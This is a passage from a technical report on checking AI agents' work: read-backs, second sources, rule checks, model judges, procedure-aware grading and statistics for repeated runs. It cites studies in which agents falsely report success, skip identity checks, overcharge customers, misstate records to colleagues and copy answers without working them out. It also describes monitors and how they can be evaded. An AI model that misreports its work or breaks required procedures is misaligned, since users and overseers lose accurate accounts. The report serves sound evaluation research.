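| One look at the data when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Checking the data once was nearly perfect for judging copies but poor for deletions. The judge accepted no bad deletions, but it also rejected all 40 good ones, so its record on deletions isn't evidence of accuracy. Orzechowski and colleagues measured all four methods against a program that checked the data every three seconds until the deadline, so that program made no errors by definition. They then let the program decide when a copying job was finished and, if necessary, send the agent back or wait longer. It accepted 109 of 112 runs, and later readings contradicted none of them. For the two models billed separately, this raised model costs by 5 to 17%.

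The check also has to run long enough to catch a fault that comes back. For one task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair broken software, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported a successful repair after a test write that happened to work before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed the checks on the final outcome.

A simulated service can have the same problem. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In the clearest case, a clinical benchmark returned a success message for each write although no record changed, and its grader accepted that message as evidence that the write had worked. A team should therefore try the read-back on its own simulation before testing an agent in it.

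### Second sources and rules that must always hold

Reading back the notice confirms that it contains $132,000, but can't show that $132,000 is wrong. To catch that error, the team picks the values that would do the most harm if wrong, gets each one from a second source, and holds the run for review if the two values differ. For the Meridian deal, a short program can take the latest exchange rate directly from the finance system and recalculate the amount.

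The second source has to be independent of the first. Two spreadsheets filled from the same old export will match, and both will be wrong. In the revenue example, adding up the rows the agent received would give $32,000 again. Checking how many rows the database table contains would show that some were missing.

Kaynar and colleagues ran into this limit with a monitor that checks answers against the tools' replies. Its code looks for the main values in an answer, recalculates totals and sends the agent back if something doesn't match. The monitor and a second model that checked for other mistakes together cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. On incomplete data, however, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor ran only after an error message, and the wrong totals matched the rows the agent had received.

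Live monitors can also look more effective than they are. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one that used no language model. It reduced the share of wrong answers mainly by withholding more answers, and withholding the same number at random would have worked just as well. Teams that test a monitor should also compare it with withholding the same number of answers at random.

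Rules that must always hold need no second source for each value. A refund can't exceed the payment, every invoice total must equal the sum of its lines, and 12 incoming emails must produce 12 recorded outcomes. To use such rules, the team:

1. writes them as code, with help from the people who do the work;
2. runs them on the data before the agent starts, to find violations that already exist;
3. runs them again afterwards and flags only the new violations;
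4. blocks the action in advance where a violation would be hard to undo.

Rules can also govern what the agent does. *Soteria* (2026) enforces rules such as rereading a file after every write. Without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 Toolathlon tasks. In one task, it fetched experiment results and wrote the output file in two calls, without looking at the existing template or the finished file. With enforcement, it broke no rules, but it also made 62 writes instead of 281, so it may have completed less work.

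### Comparing the final report with the data

In a test, the team can compare the agent's report with an independently checked outcome. Sediqin and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Take the agent's last message and use fixed text patterns to decide whether it claims success.
2. Run the grader again on the saved output, in case the recorded score was wrong.
3. Count the claim as false only if the new grading confirms the failure. If the grader can't run again, leave the case undecided.
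4. Have a model judge vote three times on how serious each false claim is, without letting it change the score.

The last step separates more serious false claims, such as declaring a required file verified after leaving it out, from overly optimistic claims about a result. The more serious kind made up 26 of 55 false claims for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In live use there is no grader to run again, but the team can still split the agent's report into separate claims and check each one against the data, for example whether the refund exists and whether the amount matches. This would catch the missing $686 refund but not the faulty Meridian run, because there the deal is marked as won and the notice contains the amount the agent reported.

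Agents can also claim more in their reports than their work supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a stand-in for the real client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. One proposed remedy is for agents to include evidence for each claim and list the checks that remain. For a refund, an office agent could give the record number and the amount it read back. Such reports would be easier to verify, but nobody has yet tested whether they change what recipients do.

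| Check | Errors it is best at catching | Use in tests | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted decoys and false replies | Lookalike records, outdated values, silent faults | Yes | No |
| Reading back | Writes that never took effect | Yes | Yes |
| Second source | Outdated or invented values, incomplete data | Yes | If an independent source exists |
| Rules that must always hold | Half-processed lists, duplicates, impossible totals | Yes | Yes |
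| Report against the data | Untrue reports of success | Yes, against the full expected result | Only for claims that the data can confirm |

### Why model judges miss false success

Having a language model read each run is a weak substitute for these methods. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on 295 τ²-bench runs and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message, scored 0.64. Giving Claude the full task specification didn't help (0.63).

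The judges mostly responded to confident language. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs in which it falsely claimed success. The judges did no better on AppWorld, a test in which agents write no closing message. They treated a long and varied series of calls as a sign of completed work, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

A simple classifier trained on the words in the agents' messages reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not used in training. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Advani had labeled the runs by looking for set phrases in the closing message, which might have made the classifier's task too easy, but a version without access to that message did almost as well. The classifier performed worse across domains,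 with its AUROC dropping to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to around 0.8.

Newer models may do better than the older ones used as judges in this study, although Claude Sonnet 5 rejected most of the good work when Orzechowski and colleagues used it as a judge. An early version of the monitor in the Kaynar experiment had a similar problem. It asked a model whether the answer was invented, and 39 of its 118 rejections were of correct answers, almost as many as the 46 that were of wrong ones. Models are much more reliable when they can compare an answer with the truth. In the same experiment, two judges given the correct answers agreed on 94% of runs. It is therefore better to give a judge the database records, or to check the records with code.

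### How many flags are right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Take 10,000 runs, of which 2% contain a hidden error. The detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. It finds 160 of the 200 errors and also flags 490 of the 9,800 good runs:

$$\frac{160}{160+490} = \frac{160}{650} \approx 0.25.$$

Only one flag in four is right. At five minutes each, the 650 flags would take a person about 54 hours to review, and 40 errors would still get through. The result depends strongly on how common the errors are:

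| Runs with a hidden error | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

A detector that worked well with an unreliable agent can become less useful as the agent improves, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Reducing false alarms then helps more than catching the last few errors. If 2% of runs are wrong, a detector that catches every error but also flags 5% of good runs would be right in only 29% of its flags. One that catches 80% of errors but flags only 1% of good runs would be right in 62%. Automatically reading back the flagged records can remove many false alarms before anyone reviews them.

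The missed errors are harder to count. The 9,350 unflagged runs still contain 40 errors, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one. Planting known errors in test runs and counting how many the detector finds takes less work. If it finds 80 out of 100, it probably catches between 71% and 87% of errors of that kind.

That estimate holds only for the mix of errors that the team planted. Suppose the detector catches 95% of writes that never took effect and 40% of outdated values. If the team plants equal numbers of both, it will measure a sensitivity of about 68%. But if four in five of the agent's real errors are outdated values and the rest are writes that never took effect, the detector will catch only 51% of the real errors.

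## Checking how a correct result was reached

An agent can also reach the right result after skipping a step that the result depended on. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a support ticket's priority based on the length of two text files. It found the files but ran the counting command on the folder's name, so it never learned how long they were. It still set the priority to 2, which was correct because the files had 20 and 18 characters and neither was over the limit of 20.

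A grader that looked only at the ticket would have passed the run, but the benchmark also checked the intermediate steps and failed it. Repeating the task wouldn't expose the problem to such a grader, because the files stay the same and an agent that always picks 2 would pass every time. But if the first file had been one character longer, it would have exceeded the limit, and the agent would not have detected this.

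The Meridian task has the same weakness. An agent that copies the support-escalation team on every win notice can pass all six assertions without looking at the parent account. If the next deal had no open escalation, the agent would copy that team unnecessarily.

Other skipped steps don't show up in the data. If an agent changes a customer's address without checking who is asking, and the caller happens to be the customer, the database looks the same as it would after a proper check. It also looks the same if an agent makes a purchase that the customer wanted but never confirmed. All of these are procedural violations, which means the agent skipped a required step or broke a rule on the way to a result, whether or not the result is correct.

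### Turning written rules into checks

A team can turn a written rule into a check on the trajectory if it can express the rule in terms of what the agent read, changed and told the user, and in what order:

| Written rule | Check on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity before changing the account | A successful identity check comes before the first change |
| Look for open escalations before announcing a deal | Before the first notice, a tool reply has shown the agent the cases on the account and its parent |
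| Use only payment methods from the customer's profile | The payment method in the call appears in an earlier reply from the profile |
| Get the customer's agreement to the price | The amount charged equals the amount in the last offer the customer accepted |
| Tell customers only what the records show | Every price, date and status in the agent's messages matches a tool reply |

Ordinary code can handle the first three. The check on escalations should look for the information, not one particular call, because an agent might find the parent account's case by listing all open cases. The last two also require reading the messages. A language model can pick out the prices, dates and promises, and code can then compare them with the data. The comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same value, such as 23:00 and 11 p.m.

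*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) automates the first step with a tool called AgentPex. A language model reads the agent's instructions and lists the rules they contain, under instructions to add none that the text doesn't state. For an airline agent in τ²-bench, this produced 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also lists forbidden sequences of calls and limits on arguments. In a hand check of ten extracted rules, nine were fully correct and one had lost a condition. A rule without its condition can flag correct behavior, so someone who knows the process should read the list before the team uses it.

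### Procedure-aware evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how many recorded successes involve violations. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and had GPT-5 judge every transcript. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, counts a run as a clean success only if it passes the benchmark's own grader and six further checks. Each of these examples comes from an airline run that the benchmark passed:

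| What the judge checked | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Actions against the policy | The agent charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69 |
| Statements about the policy | The agent told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that didn't exist |
| Statements about the data | The agent gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight at 11 p.m. |
| Statements against actions | The customer agreed to a transfer, but the agent never made it |
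| The customer's wishes | The customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate, but the agent sent it to a gift card without asking |
| The customer's questions | The agent transferred the customer without answering a question |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check:

| Model and domain | Success rate | Clean success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
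| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks also changed a ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks by the benchmark's score, but Kimi had more clean successes.

Some of these violations could do harm. In the $69 case, the agent had estimated the new fare at $200 without looking it up, and the actual fare was $340. The grader passed the run because the customer did want the upgrade, so the database ended up as expected. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, where she was listed as "regular", but still described her as a Gold member in its note to a human colleague. The colleague could then have given her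 compensation she wasn't entitled to. The grader passed this run too, because the correct end state was an unchanged database.

Other violations are much milder, such as an unnecessary transfer to a human or a correct rule quoted without its exception. Any violation, however small, disqualifies a run, so the 27% to 78% doesn't show how often customers would have come to harm. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

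They also read all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with the judge on 124 of them (95%). This is good evidence that most flags are correct, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was the judge and also had the fewest flagged successes. It may well have followed the rules best, but a review of only flagged runs can't rule out that it judged its own runs more leniently. The simulated customer also caused some of the violations. In four of Mistral's runs, the simulation ended before the agent could do what it had promised.

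### What AgentPex counts as a violation

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

Most of the violations were matters of format. The airline agent's instructions forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Breaking this rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in all of Claude's runs, including runs the benchmark marked as failed. The paper does not make clear whether 128 of Claude's 140 runs broke this rule in particular or contained a violation of any kind. If they broke this rule, only 12 runs did not, so at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes must have broken it. The 83% figure would then give almost no information about more serious violations.

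Claude also did 11 calculations without the required calculator, made seven subjective comments and skipped 30 checks after making changes. The written rules may not have required some of those checks. In the paper's main example, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent does so correctly. AgentPex flags the agent's remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense" and its failure to look up the bookings again afterwards. The failed file copies in the previous section show why checking again is sensible, but the requirement to do so here came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task.

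The model with the best average scores for following the rules also committed the most serious violations. OpenAI's o4-mini never wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, and it scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the required order of steps, against 59.2 for Claude. But it was the only one of the three models that skipped required identity checks before changing accounts, which it did seven times.

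AgentPex costs about two cents per run, so checking 600 runs would cost about $11, plus a small one-time charge for extracting the rules. Deciding which flags matter is more expensive. People reviewed 13 of its flags on telecom runs and agreed with all of them, but the sample is so small that up to about a fifth of such flags could still be wrong.

### The Trust Layer's four checks

In an October 2026 preprint, Sediqin and colleagues combine their method for finding false claims, described in the previous section, with three other checks. They call the combination a Trust Layer. It leaves the benchmark's score unchanged and adds a verdict on whether to believe that score.

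The Trust Layer re-runs the benchmark's own grading code on the saved output. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, this changed between two and nine of each model's recorded passes to failures. The grading code gave the same verdict all five times it was run on the same output, so the mismatches must have another cause, possibly a file that was present during the original grading but missing from the saved output. When the two verdicts differ, the check can't always show which one is right.

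The next check tries to trace each value that earned credit to the output of the agent's commands, the files it read or the task's instructions. If a value appears in none of these, or the agent copied it from the instructions when it was supposed to calculate it, a model judge or a fixed rule decides whether the agent earned the pass. In one task on genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, which was already in the instructions, without doing any calculation.

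The check rejected 10 of 21 passes for GPT-5.6 Sol and one of 22 for Claude Opus 5. Rejected values match the right answer, so the model didn't necessarily invent them. It could have worked them out internally, remembered leaked answers or guessed. The check is also easy to evade. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had passed it, the check caught 36 of the 38 answers that had no source, but only two of the 45 that a script had written.

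**Checking the agent's claim.** A passing result fails this check if the agent claimed success but re-grading or the saved output shows a concrete defect. This check depends on the re-run of the grader, so the check and the re-run aren't independent evidence.

One check is to repeat the run. On Agents' Last Exam, the agent does the task five more times, and all five results must fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail), though they don't have to match the original result. One Gemini run scored full marks, then zero in all five repeats, and still counted as trusted because the repeats agreed with each other.

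On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, 76 of 180 did (42.2%). The failures overlap, so the rows below don't add up:

| Check | Failed on Agents' Last Exam (of 84) | Failed on Terminal-Bench (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the grader | 34 | 24 |
| Trace the answer values | 31 | 19 |
| Test the claim | 7 | 12 |
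| Repeat the run | 20 | 68 |

### How much the strict rule matters

No single check rejected more than 41% of the passes on either benchmark. The totals are low largely because a run had to pass all four checks. If the checks failed runs independently, the failure rates in the table would leave about 22 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 81 on Terminal-Bench, close to the actual 19 and 76.

The Trust Layer also counts a pass as failed when it can't carry out a check. On Agents' Last Exam, this accounts for 11 of the 34 failures in the first row and 9 of the 31 in the second. Leaving out the ten passes whose grader couldn't run again raises the trusted share only from 22.6% to 25.7%, so missing evidence isn't the main reason the share is low.

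On Terminal-Bench, the main reason is instability between runs. This is a weakness in an agent, but it doesn't mean the recorded pass was undeserved. The other three checks produced 55 failures in total, so at least 125 of the 180 passes (69%) cleared all three. It would therefore be misleading to treat the 42.2% as the share of passes that agents earned honestly.

The four checks also leave out most of what Cao and colleagues looked for. An agent that skips an identity check can pass all four, unless the benchmark's grader tests for that. "Trusted" therefore means only that the evidence supports the score, and the agent may still have broken the rules.

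### Results or procedure

One argument for grading only the end state is that a list of required steps can penalize an agent for finding a better route than the one listed. AgentPex, for example, marked down a correct cancellation partly because the agent departed from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated. Too many trivial flags also make the serious ones easy to miss.

End-state graders can also fail good solutions. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permitted. She accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation before the agent could book. The run passed only because of this accident, since the grader required an unchanged database and would have failed the agent for making the booking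 she had just asked for. Both kinds of grader depend on how well their designers anticipated the legitimate ways to complete a task.

The case for grading an agent's procedure is strongest when people have a right to that procedure. A customer who pays $209 after agreeing to $69 has a complaint even if $209 is the correct price. A company may have a legal duty to verify a caller's identity before disclosing personal data, and guessing correctly doesn't fulfill that duty. Checking the final data can't detect either breach.

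Much of the remaining disagreement is about steps that matter only because they usually lead to the right result. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent that doesn't use the calculator and still gets the sum right has done anything wrong, and suggest that instructions should separate binding rules from advice. In the calculator case, a team can give the agent harder sums and check whether its answers are still right, without settling the question.

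This suggests a rule for choosing. For each required step, the team asks what would be wrong if the agent skipped it and the result was still correct:

| If the agent skipped the step and the result was correct | Example | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody would still have a legitimate complaint | Identity check, consent to a price, limits on who may read a file | Check the trajectory and fail the run |
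| Nobody would, but the shortcut would fail on other data | Counting the characters, opening the parent account | Grade the end state on several versions of the task |
| Nobody would, and the shortcut would work on other data too | Writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message | Record it separately, without failing the run |

For the ticket task, the second version could have a 21-character file. For the Meridian task, it could have no open escalation, and a negative assertion could forbid a notice to the support-escalation team. The agent can then choose its own route but can no longer pass by a lucky guess. A format rule moves to the first row if breaking it has consequences, for example if the company's software drops any message that accompanies a tool call.

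The team should report serious violations separately from the rest. Suppose that 420 of 600 runs reach the right end state. Of those, 18 skip an identity check or charge an amount the customer didn't accept, and another 210 contain only format slips. Violations of any kind occur in 54% of the successes, but serious ones occur in only 4%. Counting those 18 runs as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%. The team should fix these runs first, ideally by having the service itself refuse any change to an account until the identity check has succeeded.

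## Repeating runs and reporting consistency

All the grading methods described so far apply to a single run. Because an agent's results vary between runs, a team also has to run each task several times and find a fair way to summarize the results.

### Why one run per task is too few

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same evaluation is repeated. They tested three models in two agent harnesses at two settings each, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 12 configurations ran every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent differ by two points or more about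 a third of the time, so a rise from 31% to 33% on one run each is very weak evidence of progress. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

One of the settings was temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so every run should be identical. But rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and one agent's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory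 and fixed the fault.

The models in that study are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but newer agents' results also vary between runs. On ShellBench, even GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of its tasks.

A steady total can hide a lot of this variation. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 test points. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a scale of 100, yet half of the test points passed in some runs and failed in others:

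| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a mid-range model because it would expose variation, so other models may be steadier. They also describe the instability as limited to a small set of points, which understates it, since those points make up half of the test. A table like this one is worth publishing with any score because readers can calculate all the measures below from it.

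### Three measures and how to estimate them

Suppose that an agent has a probability *p* of completing a task on any one run, and that the runs don't affect each other. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Three measures describe an agent's success on a task: the chance that a single run succeeds, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the chance that all *k* succeed. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks.

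pass@k suits work where somebody can throw away the bad attempts, such as code that has to pass a set of tests before anyone uses it. It is less suitable for office agents, because a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong supplier. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business-management software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because repeated retries don't match the way its agents are meant to work.

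The team doesn't know *p*. It has *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded. Now imagine writing each result on a card and drawing *k* cards without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible hands, $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. The shares of hands give the estimates:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

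If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all *k* separate runs in a set succeed is exactly $p^k$. The average over every possible set has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The same argument works for pass@k.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36, because 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs contain only successes. Only two runs failed, so every group of three includes at least one success and pass@3 is 1. Three future attempts could still all fail.

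Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, overestimates pass^3 on average. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that raising the observed rate to the power k is equivalent to sampling the runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count more than once. For example, if a task has a true success rate of 50%, the chance that two runs both succeed is 0.25, which is the true pass^2. Squaring the rate observed in two runs gives 1 after two successes, 0.25 after one and 0 after none, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The average estimate is therefore 0.375, 50% higher than the true value.

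The formulas need counts of separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows what happens when they are given counts of unit tests instead. Two imaginary agents submit one solution each. The first passes four of its ten tests and the second passes two of five. The formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second, even though both passed 40% of their tests and neither ran more than once. Counting the six Meridian assertions as runs would be the same mistake. Five runs are also too few to estimate pass^10 without further assumptions, because *k* can't be larger than *n*.

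Teams also need a rule for runs that produce no result. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, calculates pass^k only over cases that have a gradable answer in every attempt. Dropping a case is reasonable if the evaluation harness broke, but repeating the run is better. If the agent crashed or ran out of steps, the team should count the run as a failure, because dropping the case would remove evidence of unreliability.

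### The same average from very different agents

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same pass@1 as one that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks. Their pass^5 values are 0.33 and 0.80. Real agents fall somewhere in between:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 33% |
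| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 73% | 97% | 47% | 20% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 76% | 49% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 53% | 16% | 0.5% |

The last column raises the overall pass@1 to the fifth power. The result is far too low for the real agents, because some tasks are easy for them and others are nearly impossible. So the team has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

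Over more runs, the gap between the tasks an agent solves at least once and those it solves every time can be very wide. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its results varied between runs on roughly 42%.

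Tasks that an agent solves in some runs but not others should be read first, because the task itself may be causing the inconsistency. An unclear request has several sensible readings, and the agent may choose a different one each time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state clearly what the grader required, the agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%.

Five successes in five runs don't prove that an agent is reliable on a task. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will pass all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the 15 AgentLens points with perfect records would probably fail in a longer test.

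### Princeton's consistency formula

pass^k rewards accuracy as well as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate the two, so their February 2026 preprint defined the consistency of one task as

$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the results. The idea was to give 1 to an agent that always gets the same outcome and lower scores to agents with more mixed ones.

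Every mixed result scored zero. For four successes in five runs, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The sample variance divides by one less than the number of runs, which makes it 5/4 times as large, or 0.20. The formula gives 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, and the software replaced negative scores with zero. The factor of 5/4 is the same for every mixed result in five runs, so the formula always gives −0.25.

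Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now uses $(2\hat p-1)^2$:

| Successes in five runs | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton University attributes the problem to the sample variance, but replacing that alone would not have fixed it. Without the factor of 5/4, the variance of pass/fail results is exactly $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so the fraction would equal 1 and every mixed result would still score zero. The corrected formula works because it also changes the denominator to ¼, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have.

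$$1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{1/4} = (2\hat p-1)^2.$$

For the AgentLens results, the old formula gives 16/32 = 0.50, the share of test points with the same outcome every time, and the corrected formula gives 0.59. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so anyone quoting Princeton's outcome consistency should check which formula produced it.

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but chance makes it look more consistent than it is, so it averages 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with ten. With one run, every agent scores 1. Comparisons therefore need the same number of runs for each agent.

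An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing the same way every time. On the tracker's leaderboard, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 79.1% accuracy has 0.81. *CliniCARE-Bench* therefore splits agreement between runs into pass^k and the share of cases where the agent gives the same wrong answer every time. A team that reports consistency should also report pass^k.

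### How precise the average is

A score also needs a margin of error, which is easy to miscalculate when runs are repeated. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. Some tasks are harder for the agent than others, so the average score depends on which tasks are in the test. The agent's results also vary between runs of the same task.

Let $p_i$ be the agent's true success rate on task *i*. With *n* runs, the observed rate for that task has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Write $V_{\text{run}}$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks that could have been in the test, and $V_{\text{task}}$ for the variance of $p_i$ between those tasks. The observed rate of a randomly chosen task then has a variance of $V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}/n$. If the *M* tasks are independent, averaging them divides this by *M*:

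$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}/n}{M}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

For pass/fail results the two variances always add up to the mean times one minus the mean. With a mean of 0.6 they add up to 0.24, so suppose each is 0.12. An even split is realistic: for DeepSWE-preview, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks implies that both variances are about 0.11. Here are several ways to spend the runs:

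| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. With 200 tasks and five runs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 65%.

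A common mistake is to treat 200 tasks run five times each as 1,000 independent results. This gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is right only for 1,000 different tasks. In a simulated example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct value was 7.3.

To avoid the mistake, the team can calculate one success rate per task, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The resulting standard error includes both sources of uncertainty. For the AgentLens results, the standard deviation is 0.316 across 32 test points, so the standard error is about 5.6 points on a score of 72.5%. The same method works for pass^k, using the per-task estimate in place of the success rate. GLM-5.1's pass^5 of 47% has a standard error of about nine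 points.

All this assumes the team wants to know about tasks beyond those in the test. If it cares only about these 200 tasks, $V_{\text{task}}$ drops out and five runs give an error of 1.1 points. *BC-Bench* publishes this narrower kind of interval, calculated from the scores of five complete runs, and says that it covers only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. Both kinds are legitimate, but a buyer who uses the narrower one to predict performance on new tasks will be overconfident.

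### Tasks on the same service fail together

If an agent misunderstands how one calendar handles time zones, it may fail every task that uses that calendar, so these tasks aren't independent, just like tasks from the same template. Milletarì and Kundu handle this by repeating the same step one level higher. With *S* services, *m* tasks on each and *n* runs per task,

$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{V_{\text{service}}}{S} + \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{Sm} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{Smn},$$

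where $V_{\text{task}}$ now covers only differences between tasks on the same service.

There is little evidence on the size of $V_{\text{service}}$. Milletarì and Kundu report that a Qwen model's success rate in five business scenarios, with about 100 tasks each, ranged from 46% in consulting services to 64% in retail. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation between scenarios is about 6.5 points. Individual services probably differ more than broad scenarios do, so we assume a standard deviation of 10 points. That makes $V_{\text{service}}$ 0.01 and leaves 0.11 for $V_{\text{task}}$ and 0.12 for $V_{\text{run}}$.

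With ten services, 20 tasks on each and five runs per task, the standard error is 4.1 points, not the 2.7 calculated earlier. Writing 800 more tasks for the same ten services and running all 1,000 once would reduce it to 3.5. Spreading 200 tasks over 40 services, still with five runs each, would reduce it further, to 3.0.

The formula assigns each task to one service, but the Meridian task uses three. A team can group such tasks by the service that matters most or by their combination of services. The first term disappears if the services aren't a sample of a larger set. A company that uses only ten services and tests all ten has no others to generalize to, so it should spend its money on tasks and runs.

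### Pricing a plan

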